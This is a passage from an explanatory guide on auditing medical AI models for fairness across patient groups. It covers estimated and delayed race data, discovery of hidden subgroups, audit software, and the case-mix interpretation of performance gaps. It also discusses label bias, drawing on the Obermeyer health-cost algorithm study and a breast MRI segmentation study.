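If race is missing, an auditor can estimate it. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) starts from the racial make-up of people with the patient's surname, adjusts it for the make-up of the area where they live, and gives a probability for each racial group. *STRATA* (2025) cites a 15.1% error rate for BISG on Florida voters, and a study of small-business lending in which such errors biased measured disparities by up to 43%. The bias can go either way. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), mortgage studies that used estimated race tended to overstate disparities, and the results depended heavily on the probability threshold for assigning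 someone to a group. An auditor can avoid choosing a threshold by using the probabilities directly, so that a patient with a 70% chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black patient, with the remaining 0.3 divided among the other groups.

### Race data that arrive late

Race data may also be missing on the day of the audit and turn up later. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, using the records of 5.3 million adults from more than 1,000 American primary care practices. Changes to the records were dated, so the team could see when each patient's race first became available. For 73% of patients it came later than it could have, and for more than half the delay was at least 60 days. The dates show when information reached a national registry, so a hospital that uses its own records may see shorter delays.

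The team then replayed an audit of 1.78 million patients from the first quarter of 2018, calculating how common three diagnoses, two procedures and one blood test were in each racial group. At first they used only the 59% of patients whose race was available when the quarter ended. They repeated the calculation as more race data arrived, keeping the health data fixed so that any change in the results came from the race data alone.

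The early figures were off by an average of 2.15 percentage points, and most were too low. For Hispanic patients, the early rate of a blood test used in diabetes was 5.6 points too low. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the later data showed a difference of more than five points. For single practices, 13% of the estimates were off by more than ten points, though small numbers of patients probably explain some of these errors.

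Gosciak and colleagues measured how common health outcomes were and did not test a model. Their results still matter for model audits because the patients with delayed race data were older, had more visits and were less healthy. An audit done before those data arrived would leave out many of the patients a hospital most needs its model to work for. Estimating race from names and addresses improved the average estimate of how common each of the six outcomes was, but improved the estimated gaps between groups for only three.

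It took three years for race to be recorded for 99.85% of these patients. No hospital would wait that long, but it can audit early, report the share of patients with no recorded race, and repeat the calculation as the data fill in. Any such audit will still miss some patients. The study excluded about 11% of patients because their race was never recorded in a usable form.

### Combined groups

Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, studied a model that predicts death in intensive care, using MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. To compare patients, they divided 4,400 test stays into 30 groups, each a combination of ethnicity, sex and insurance. The groups ranged from 9 to 817 patients, and half had five deaths or fewer.

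The model flagged 81% of the Black patients who died. Among Black women insured by Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, it flagged 17 of the 18 who died (94%). Among Black women with neither Medicare nor Medicaid, it flagged two of the five who died (40%). Both rates are uncertain because the counts are so small, with Wilson intervals of 74% to 99% and 12% to 77%. An exact test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.02, which would be notable if these were the only two groups anyone had planned to compare. But thirty groups make 435 possible pairs, and some will differ this much by chance.

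The differences in false positive rates are better supported, because far more patients survive than die. Among patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other", the rate was 28% overall, but 21% for women with neither Medicare nor Medicaid and 37% for women on Medicare, with roughly 100 survivors in each of these two groups of women. So the single-characteristic figures do obscure differences within groups, although the most striking number in the study is weak evidence for this.

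Adding characteristics quickly makes the problem worse, because five characteristics with three categories each produce 243 groups. Al Noman and colleagues restricted their main comparison to groups with at least 100 patients and five deaths, but five deaths are still too few to estimate sensitivity usefully. An alternative is shrinkage, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, with the strongest effect on the smallest groups. This prevents extreme results based on a handful of patients, but it can hide a real failure in a small group. An auditor who has a clinical reason to worry about a particular combination of characteristics would do better to name it in the plan and collect data from more patients.

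### Groups suggested by the people involved

Medical staff and patients may know of at-risk groups that demographic data would not reveal. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI. Of these, 90% used demographic groups and only 14% used clinical ones, such as patients with a particular disease.

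They also interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools under consideration at Stanford Health Care, and identified 11 groups. The first tool advises doctors when a repeat blood test is unlikely to show anything new. One clinician worried about patients restarting blood thinners after a bleed, who need several more days of tests even if their results look stable. Another mentioned dialysis, which makes blood results fluctuate.

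The second tool looks for a rare thickening of the heart muscle in electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A developer pointed out that a pattern suggesting the disease in someone of northern European ancestry can be normal in a young Black athlete. The third tool predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Interviewees pointed to people with limited English, who may not understand their discharge instructions and whom none of the 73 studies had examined as a group.

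These are mostly suspicions, because Mahamadou and colleagues did not measure whether the tools performed worse for the groups. One developer did say that earlier versions of the readmission tool had performed worse for some patients, including those with diabetes or mental illness. Some of the concerns are about what happens after the prediction, since an accurate score won't help a patient who cannot read a medicine label. But the interviews are cheap, and the hospital learns from them which groups to compare and why. It may then find that it doesn't reliably record the relevant characteristic, such as unstable housing, and has to start collecting it.

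### Searching for groups nobody has named

Software can also search the test set for patients on whom the model performs poorly. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) describes AFISP, a program that does this using records that list patients' characteristics. The researchers tested it on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using data from 60,998 hospital stays and 91 characteristics, mostly other illnesses.

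AFISP first estimates how large the model's errors tend to be for patients with given characteristics, and gathers the patients with the largest expected errors. It shrinks this set until its AUC falls below a chosen minimum, here 0.944, which happened at about 10% of the stays. A second program then looks for descriptions of up to three characteristics that distinguish these patients from everyone else. Finally, AFISP discards any described group whose AUC is not significantly below the minimum after a Holm–Bonferroni correction, or whose errors are only slightly larger than other patients'.

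AFISP was left with 13 groups. The model's AUC was 0.986 overall but 0.81 among 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. An older program, SliceFinder, checked all 34,716 groups defined by one or two characteristics and reported 748, including AFISP's 13. Many of the 748 contained nearly the same patients under different descriptions. In 50 simulations with one planted group on which the model performed poorly, SliceFinder found the group 95% of the time and AFISP 83%. SliceFinder is more thorough, but it gives experts far more to read and becomes very slow with thousands of characteristics.

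Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the 13 groups on the same patients the program had used to find them. A model will tend to look worse than it really is on groups chosen because it did badly on them. The AUCs are also low at least partly because it is harder to rank patients who are all seriously ill than to tell the seriously ill from the healthy.

Images have no list of characteristics to search, so the equivalent method for images, slice discovery, makes its own groups. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes the usual steps. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, which the software sometimes shortens. A clustering program then groups images with similar numbers, and the software ranks the groups by how badly the model being tested performs on them.

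Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied this method to a model that detects an enlarged heart, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. The method produced 15 groups, and the model's accuracy across them ranged from 61% to 92%. Across groups defined by recorded characteristics, such as sex, race or the angle of the X-ray, it ranged only from 80% to 94%.

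In the worst group, the model flagged 98% of patients who had an enlarged heart and 98% of those who did not. Such results need careful interpretation because the clustering used the model's own predictions. It could therefore gather flagged images into one group, and any such group will have high sensitivity and many false alarms by construction. Other groups were easier to interpret. One contained many images with pacemakers, which would give an investigator something to check. Some had no explanation in the data. Two groups that both contained many tubes and other support devices differed by 24 points in sensitivity, and Bissoto and colleagues could not say why.

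A cluster can also suggest the wrong explanation. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites research showing that models which fail on a discovered slice often do not fail on the whole group the slice seems to represent. If a cluster of errors contains many pacemakers, it is still only a hypothesis that the model performs poorly on images with pacemakers. To test it, the auditor should measure performance on all such images, including those the model got right, preferably using patients who were not part of the search.

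### Audit software

Free software can do most of the calculations. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, calculates almost any measure for each group and can add bootstrap intervals to the results. AI Fairness 360, from IBM, has many more fairness metrics than Fairlearn. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, takes a table of scores, outcomes and group memberships and produces a report comparing each group with a reference group.

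| Software | Compares groups | Compares similar patients | Searches for unnamed groups | Includes corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Yes, on measures the user chooses | No | No | Yes |
| AI Fairness 360 | Yes, on a large set of metrics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aequitas | Yes, against a reference group | No | No | Only in later versions |
| EquiLense | Yes | Yes, between groups | No | No |

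Souligne (2026) writes that existing tools mainly compare one characteristic at a time, and offers Fairlogue, a program for comparing combined groups. Fairlearn can already divide patients by several characteristics at once if the user chooses, so the harder problem is that each combination has too few patients, which software can't fix.

EquiLense, the newest of the four in the table, asks whether similar patients from different groups get similar scores. Xu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI*, call its measure the mean predicted probability difference (MPPD). For each patient in a reference group, the software finds every patient with a closely similar clinical profile, based on features such as age, weight, other illnesses and type of surgery. It takes the difference between the two predicted risks in each pair, ignores which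 is higher, and averages these differences for each group:

MPPD(A, B) = average of |risk of patient i − risk of patient j| over all matched pairs, with i in group A and j in group B

The team tried the measure on a model of delirium after surgery, using records of 59,047 patients aged 50 or over. The predicted risks of two similar patients differed by an average of 7.4 percentage points when both were White, and by 11.9 points when one was White and the other Asian. Without the comparison between White patients, the whole 11.9 points would look like an effect of race. The measure does not include the direction of the difference, so it does not show whether the model gave Asian patients higher or lower risks.

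When Xu and colleagues removed race from the model's inputs, the MPPD fell for most pairs of groups, while the AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.77. They read the lower MPPD as an improvement in fairness, but a fall is almost guaranteed, because a model that uses little except the features that define similarity must give similar patients similar scores. The health-spending algorithm could have done well on such a test, because its fault was in what it predicted.

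EquiLense matches patients using cosine similarity, which treats each patient's features as an arrow and compares only the arrows' directions. After the usual rescaling of the data, the arrow for someone slightly above average on every feature points in the same direction as the arrow for someone far above average, so the software would match a mildly ill patient with a very ill one. Users can choose a different measure of distance, and should check a sample of the matched pairs with a clinician before trusting the result.

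## Deciding whether a gap is a fault in the model

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that blaming the model for a gap between groups is often a mistake, even when an audit has found the gap too large to put down to chance. The best possible model usually still performs unequally when groups differ in their mix of cases, so a gap alone doesn't show that a better model would perform more equally.

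### Why the best possible model performs unequally

Pfohl and colleagues define the best possible model as one that gives each patient the true probability of the outcome among all patients with the same inputs. Statisticians call this model Bayes-optimal. It still makes errors, because patients with identical inputs can have different outcomes. The number of errors it makes in a group depends on how many of the group's patients have outcomes that are hard to predict.

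The model in the running example could be the best possible for its inputs. Its scores are calibrated in both groups, but its sensitivity is 59% in group A and 38% in group B. In group B, a larger share of the people who go on to have the outcome looked low-risk beforehand. A model retrained on the same inputs could not distinguish them from people who looked the same and stayed well.

The argument assumes that the records are accurate, that they represent the patients the hospital will treat, and that predicting accurately for each group is good for that group. Pfohl and colleagues warn against taking these assumptions for granted.

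### Four ways in which groups can differ

Which fairness criteria the best model meets depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues describe four simple cases, which they call shifts.

Under covariate shift, the groups have different mixes of inputs, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk. For example, when a model predicts flu complications in two groups, one group might be older than the other, but age and medical history affect risk in the same way in both.

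In outcome shift, the reverse case, both groups have the same mix of inputs, but patients with the same inputs have different risks depending on their group. The UK Biobank model that left out ethnicity had this problem and underestimated diabetes risk in Asian participants. Real groups usually differ in their inputs as well.

The other two cases apply to diagnosis, where the disease produces the inputs. Under label shift, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a chest X-ray collection in which more men than women have the disease. Under presentation shift, the disease is equally common in both groups but looks different in each. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an example in which patients in different places have ultrasound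 scans at different stages of the disease because referral policies are inconsistent.

The table shows which criterion, if any, the best model is certain to meet in each case. The two criteria are sufficiency (equal risk at each score) and equalized odds (equal error rates).

| Difference between the groups | Best model without group as an input | Best model with group as an input |
|---|---|---|
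| Covariate shift | Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
| Outcome shift | Neither | Sufficiency |
| Label shift | Equalized odds | Sufficiency |
| Presentation shift | Neither | Sufficiency |

Under label shift, a disease is more common in one group than in another, but ill patients' X-rays look alike in both groups, and so do healthy patients'. A model that uses only the X-ray will therefore flag the same share of ill patients in each group, and the same share of healthy patients. However, a given score will mean a higher risk in the group where the disease is more common. Adding each patient's group as an input corrects the scores but makes the error rates unequal.

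Leaving group membership out of a model's inputs makes little difference if it can be predicted from the other inputs. Pfohl and colleagues show that when those inputs reveal group membership almost perfectly, the best model behaves as though group membership were also an input.

None of the four cases guarantees equal performance on every measure. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) argues this most strongly for presentation shift, where there is no reason to expect the disease to be equally predictable in all groups. It concludes that performance gaps alone are unlikely to be a meaningful measure of bias.

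### Simulated patients and census records

Pfohl and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data. For each kind of shift, they generated 70,000 records, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the rest. Using group membership improved predictions in every case except covariate shift and a version in which the inputs already revealed the group. As the model improved, net benefit rose, but sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged) often moved in opposite directions. An auditor who looked only at sensitivity could therefore conclude that a model had got worse when it had improved.

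The simulations agree with the theory, but the team built the simulated data to fit the theory's assumptions, and real data are messier. In its only real examples, which were not medical, the team used California census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 and who had public health insurance. Differences in the inputs explained much of the gap between racial groups for income but generally not for insurance, where adding race to the model improved predictions for nearly every group.

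The income model also had what looks like a real fault. Its scores were wrong for a group labelled "Other", which combined several Indigenous and Pacific Islander populations and made up 8,910 of about 950,000 people. Adding race as an input did not correct the scores, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group was too small for the shared model to fit it well.

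### Weighting one group to resemble another

An auditor can test whether case mix explains a gap by weighting patients so that the groups have the same mix, then comparing performance again. In the running example, the auditor can give group B the same score distribution as group A. Each patient in B is weighted by the share of A's patients who have that patient's score, divided by the share of B's who do.

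| Score | Group B: patients | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted patients with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80 | 0.20/0.08 = 2.5 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 220 | 0.30/0.22 = 1.36 | 300 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 700 | 0.50/0.70 = 0.71 | 500 | 25 |

B's sensitivity becomes 120/205, or 59%, the same as A's. So the whole gap comes from the difference in how the scores are distributed.

The weighting makes the result less certain, because 48 patients now account for 120 of the 205 cases. Pfohl and colleagues avoid very large weights by weighting the whole population to resemble each group in turn, then comparing the model's performance on that weighted population with its actual performance on the group. They also consider weighting by the inputs or the outcome instead of the score. If the model doesn't use group membership, weighting by inputs removes the gap under covariate shift, and weighting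 by outcome removes it under label shift. So the weighting that removes the gap suggests how the groups differ.

Weighting by score is the least demanding version. It is equivalent to testing for sufficiency, so the gap in the example was bound to disappear once we assumed the scores were calibrated. It is harder to explain why B has so few high scores.

Suppose staff seldom order a certain blood test for patients in B. With the test, the model would have moved 30 of the 220 patients who score 0.2 up to 0.6 (18 of them have the outcome), moved 80 down to 0.05 (4 have it) and left 110 at 0.2 (22 have it). In total, 44 of the 220 have the outcome, so the score of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated even though it combines patients at three different levels of risk. With the test, the hospital would flag 110 patients in B and catch 66 of the 127 with the outcome, which is 52% instead of 38%. About two-thirds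 of the original gap would then be due to missing tests, and the weighted evaluation would still give 59% for both groups.

Weighting by inputs has a similar weakness. Under covariate shift, any model that doesn't use group membership will pass, including a useless one, because it gives the same prediction to patients with the same inputs. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate errors caused by a poor fit from errors that even the best model would make.

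To find out whether staff measure one group less thoroughly, an auditor has to look at the measurements themselves. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared the laboratory tests that Black and White emergency patients received at two American teaching hospitals. The study paired patients of the same age and sex who had the same main complaint and the same triage score, which is the staff's rating of how urgent a case is.

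### What to hold constant

The same problem arises when auditors match patients on particular characteristics. *Prediction of Influenza Complications* (Wolk, Lanyado and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built for Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, to find unvaccinated people at high risk from flu. The model was significantly more sensitive for White patients than for Black patients. When the team compared patients of similar ages, sensitivity was 41.6% for White patients and 40.3% for Black patients, and the difference was no longer significant. A rule that flagged everyone over 65 would have favoured White patients even more, which suggests that the Black patients who had complications tended to be younger.

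Age did not explain every gap. Among patients of similar ages, sensitivity was still 40% for White patients and 26% for Asian patients, although the interval for Asian patients ran from 15% to 38%. Before age-matching, the model was more sensitive for people on Medicare than for people recently on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. After age-matching, this reversed, and sensitivity was 54% for Medicare patients and 59% for Medicaid patients.

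When patients were matched on age, the model caught 46% of the women who had complications and 40% of the men. When they were also matched on the number of visits in the past five years, it caught 38% of both. Wolk and colleagues treat the number of visits as a measure of how much data the model has on each patient. If men visit less, the model has less data on them, and matching on visits hides the effect of that difference. The difference in data is a likely source of the gap, but it doesn't make the gap acceptable, because the men whom the model misses are just as ill.

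Holding age constant is easier to defend because age directly affects the risk of complications. Auditors cannot use a statistical test to decide what to hold constant. The decision requires someone who knows why the groups differ, and Pfohl and colleagues likewise advise choosing controls based on knowledge of how the data arose.

### Patients who never enter the data

Weighting can't help if patients who have the outcome are more likely to be missing from the records. Suppose half of the group B patients who have the outcome go to another hospital and never appear in the dataset. Of the 80 patients in B who score 0.6, the records would then show 24 with the outcome and 32 without, a rate of 43%.

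This can lead an auditor to fault a sound model or pass a faulty one. The original model, whose scores are correct, would seem to overestimate risk in B. A new model trained on these records, with group as an input, would learn to give the same patients a score of 0.43. It would appear perfectly calibrated in a test on similar records, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would flag nobody in B.

Pfohl and colleagues work out when this happens. If entry into the data depends only on patients' inputs or their group, the best model that takes group as an input remains correct for the full population. If entry depends only on the outcome, the scores will be wrong to the same extent in every group. If it depends on both the outcome and the group, as in the example, the model can lose both calibration and sufficiency. Simulations supported these conclusions, including one in which the data included half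 of the people with the outcome in one group and a quarter in the other.

An auditor can't detect this kind of selection from the selected records alone. They need to know how patients entered the dataset and, ideally, have some follow-up on patients who were left out. Faulty labels can mislead an auditor in a similar way.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

Researchers have argued about case mix most openly over chest X-rays. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) defined bias as a difference in performance between groups. It found that models trained on three public datasets were more likely to report "no finding" for ill patients from underserved groups.

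Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that differences in age and disease could produce the same pattern. In CheXpert, one of the datasets, "no finding" was the correct label for 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, and for 14% to 21% of younger women. They argued that a single threshold is bound to give unequal error rates when groups differ this much.

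Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) had tested that explanation on two of the datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. They set each threshold to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. For "no finding", where a false positive is an ill patient whom the model calls healthy, the rate among Black patients was about 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. The team then redrew the test sets so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. The rates moved close to 20% in every group, and in CheXpert the gap seemed to disappear.

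After the same correction, the models still flagged Black patients less often for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, whether or not they had the condition. In CheXpert, the AUC for Black patients was also lower. Glocker and colleagues concluded that the models really were worse at detecting effusion in these patients, but could not establish why. The two results came from the same models and images, so auditors need to check each diagnosis separately.

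They also tested each model on the other dataset and found similar gaps, which they took as a sign that the make-up of the test sets caused them. That inference is weaker, because two models trained on similar American data could have learned the same fault.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) examined a main set of 117 chest X-ray models covering 13 findings. When the team pooled the hospitals, the racial group with the most false positives typically had 21 more per 100 X-rays without the finding than the group with the fewest. Within a single hospital, the typical difference was 12 in MIMIC-CXR and 6 in CheXpert, where chance alone would produce about 4 and 3. Much of the pooled gap therefore came from differences between hospitals. But 88 of the 117 models still had a significant gap after the team also compared patients of similar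 age and X-rays taken from the same angle.

Within each hospital, none of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUC. Lotfinia and colleagues infer that the gaps arise mostly at the threshold and not in how well the models rank patients. The evidence for equal ranking is limited, because a difference in AUC typically had to exceed about 0.08 in MIMIC-CXR, or 0.065 in CheXpert, to be significant. The remaining false positive gaps don't prove a fault either, because the groups may differ in ways the datasets don't record, such as how advanced the disease is.

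Comparing a model with doctors can help show whether a gap is the model's fault. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one chest X-ray model had larger gaps between groups than radiologists did. If some groups' X-rays were just harder to read, radiologists ought to struggle with them too. The result is evidence that case mix doesn't explain the whole gap, though it isn't decisive, because radiologists may have a higher or lower threshold than the model for calling an image abnormal.

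### When case mix does explain the gap

A statistical explanation for the gap does not help the patients the model misses. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge the argument that the harm may be the same whatever the cause, and Glocker and colleagues note that a higher false positive rate for "no finding" would leave some patients more likely to go undiagnosed. In the running example, the model misses 79 of the 127 patients in B who have the outcome. Weighting the results makes B's sensitivity equal to A's, but the model still misses the same 79 patients.

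The hospital could still catch more patients by lowering the threshold to 0.1 for everyone, which would raise sensitivity to 88% in A and 72% in B. The model would catch 104 more patients across the two groups and raise 416 more false alarms, which might be acceptable if a flag leads only to a quick examination. A new test that picked out the ill patients among those with low scores would do more for B, because most of B's missed patients have low scores.

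The cause of the gap matters mainly because it determines the remedy. If the model fits one group badly, the developers should change the model. If a referral policy delays scans for patients in one district, even the best possible model may detect their disease less reliably or at a different stage. That gap is a bias, because the patients' medical needs do not justify the delay, but the hospital would do better to change the referral policy than to retrain the model.

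## Checking the outcome the model was trained to predict

The audits described so far treat the recorded outcome as correct. If it is biased, comparing the model's accuracy between groups can't reveal the bias, because the auditor measures accuracy against the same recorded outcome that the model was trained to predict.

In the running example, suppose staff overlook a third of the real cases in group B, at every score, and none in group A.

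| Score | Group B: patients | Recorded with the outcome | Really with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80 | 48 (60%) | 72 (90%) |
| 0.2 | 220 | 44 (20%) | 66 (30%) |
| 0.05 | 700 | 35 (5%) | 53 (7.5%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 127 | 191 |

The model passes a calibration test because its scores match the records perfectly, but a patient in B who scores 0.2 has a true risk of 30%. In the records, the outcome looks much rarer in B than in A, but it is actually almost as common (19% against 20.5%). Sensitivity in B is 38% whether calculated from recorded or true outcomes, so it would not alert the auditor that the model misses 119 patients there rather than 79. A better model that also flagged the 40 lower-scoring patients whose outcomes are missing from the records would look worse, because the audit would count them as false alarms.

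To find this fault, an auditor needs evidence about patients' health that doesn't come from the label.

### The health-cost algorithm

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had such evidence from a large academic hospital for the commercial health-spending algorithm. They do not name the manufacturer, but the commentary *The doctor's blind spot* identifies it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

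The hospital used the algorithm to choose patients for a care-management programme, which offered dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their medical costs the next year. Race was not an input. Predicting cost seemed reasonable because sicker people generally receive more care, and most of the industry also predicted cost. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost.

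The algorithm did well by that standard. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, all insured, using data from 2013 to 2015. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The researchers then found that, at the score that qualified a patient automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. The difference in long-term blood sugar alone would imply a 30% difference in mortality.

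Spending explained the discrepancy. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. A simple comparison of average spending would have hidden this gap, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Obermeyer and colleagues could not establish why Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. They suggest practical barriers such as transport and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

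### Retraining on other labels

To estimate how much the bias mattered, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No retrained model produced this result, though people often quote it as the effect of correcting the algorithm. The swaps relied on knowing how ill each patient was, which a model would have to predict.

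The retraining was a separate experiment. The team built three models, again without race, that differed only in their label. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year. The team trained each model on two-thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

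| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top-scoring group. The hospital would have become somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, but almost no worse at finding those with avoidable costs. The evidence that the chronic-conditions label is better comes from comparing how sick patients of different races were at the same score, since the higher Black share doesn't prove it alone.

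Doctors did little to offset the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

### The work with the manufacturer

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the patients, inputs and training process the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

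This is good evidence that the label was the source of the bias, since only the label had changed and the gap moved as expected. It is weaker evidence about the size of the improvement. The new label was partly a measure of health, so a model trained on it was likely to do better when judged by chronic conditions. Blood pressure, which was not part of the label, would have made a more independent test. The result also comes from stored data, and the teams were still working on a version for hospitals when the paper came out.

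Some of the same researchers later helped other organisations look for this fault. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) describes their work with dozens of health care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. It reports that algorithms trained to predict the wrong outcome were far more common than those that predicted the right outcome badly for some groups. The organisations were not a random sample, so the true proportion could be different.

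Runquist (2026) wrote in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* that American health systems were adopting AI faster than they were adopting the governance needed to detect inequity. Runquist offered them a checklist to use before buying a tool.

### How to choose a label

The first step is to write down what the decision is for. The playbook calls this the ideal target and contrasts it with the actual target, the variable the model predicts. Finding the actual target can take some work. In the playbook's example, the head of a population health team describes a tool as a "risk engine" that finds patients who need attention. Only the developer's promotional material reveals that it predicts next year's costs.

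The auditor then lists the labels that the data could supply. None will fully match the ideal target, because databases don't record future health needs. For the Stanford deterioration model, the ideal target might be whether a patient would benefit from a doctor's visit in the next few hours. Its present label includes transfers to intensive care and deaths. Transfers depend on staff decisions. Deaths depend less on those decisions, but they are rare and leave out patients saved by prompt treatment. Another candidate is a set of laboratory results that indicate failing organs, but its reliability depends on the hospital's testing.

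The auditor next compares patients from the two groups who have the same scores. This is the test for sufficiency, with an independent measure of health in place of the label. If patients in B are consistently sicker than patients in A with the same scores, the scores understate B's need. The cause could be the label or a poor fit to group B, so the auditor should also run the ordinary sufficiency test on the label. In the health-cost case, the scores matched the label in both groups but did not match health, which pointed to the label as the cause.

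A hospital can do this without access to the model, as long as it has the scores and the patients' records. It should use several measures of health, because each has its own faults. A count of diagnosed illnesses leaves out undiagnosed ones, so if Black patients see doctors less often, the count of 4.8 may be too low. Blood tests depend less on a doctor's judgement, but results exist only for patients who were tested.

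If the label looks faulty, developers retrain the model on each candidate replacement, keeping everything else the same. They compare which patients each version would select, how ill those patients are, and what the hospital would lose on the other outcomes. If no candidate is good enough, the playbook advises collecting new data, and suspending the algorithm if that fails.

The final choice of label is partly a judgement about what the programme is for. Predicting cost could be defensible if the programme were meant purely to save money, though Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management does not reduce costs overall. It works mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations, and it raises spending on primary care. They also note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. But a very ill patient can gain little from an extra nurse, and none of the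 three labels measures how much a patient would benefit.

### Labels drawn by people and machines

A segmentation model outlines structures such as tumours in medical images. Its labels are outlines made by radiologists or by other software, and developers use them to train and test the model. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) uses a public collection of breast MRI scans from 1,506 patients. Each scan has one outline by an expert and one by a machine, so the researchers could see what happens when only the machine's outline is available.

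The Dice score measures agreement between two outlines. It is twice the area or volume they share, divided by the sum of their sizes, so a score of 1 means they match exactly. Compared with the experts' outlines, the machine outlines scored above 0.8 only about 70% as often for patients aged 40 or under as for those aged 55 or over. Age accounted for about 1% of the variation between individual scans, so this systematic difference was small compared with the differences between individuals.

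The team then trained a series of models on 349 patients from each of three age groups, varying the labels or the mix of cases. The table gives the average Dice scores for the youngest and oldest groups.

| Outlines used in training | Outlines used in testing | 40 and under | 55 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert | Machine | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
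| Machine for the younger group's best-outlined cases, expert for the rest | Expert | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
| Machine for the older group's best-outlined cases, expert for the rest | Expert | 0.730 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
| Expert, with the same mix of easy and hard cases at each age | Expert | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
| Machine | Expert | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The first two rows describe the same model. Testing it against the machine outlines made the gap look 40% larger than it was, which Parikh and colleagues call the biased ruler effect. A faulty label can therefore exaggerate a gap, not only hide one as the cost label did.

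The next three rows test possible explanations for the gap that remained under expert labels. Parikh and colleagues first tested whether the model was sensitive to label quality by replacing the expert outlines with machine ones in cases where the machine had done well. They report no meaningful effect. That is fair for the younger group, but replacing the outlines in the older group widened the gap to 0.057, about as much as the biased ruler did. The test was also mild, because the expert and machine outlines already agreed closely in these cases.

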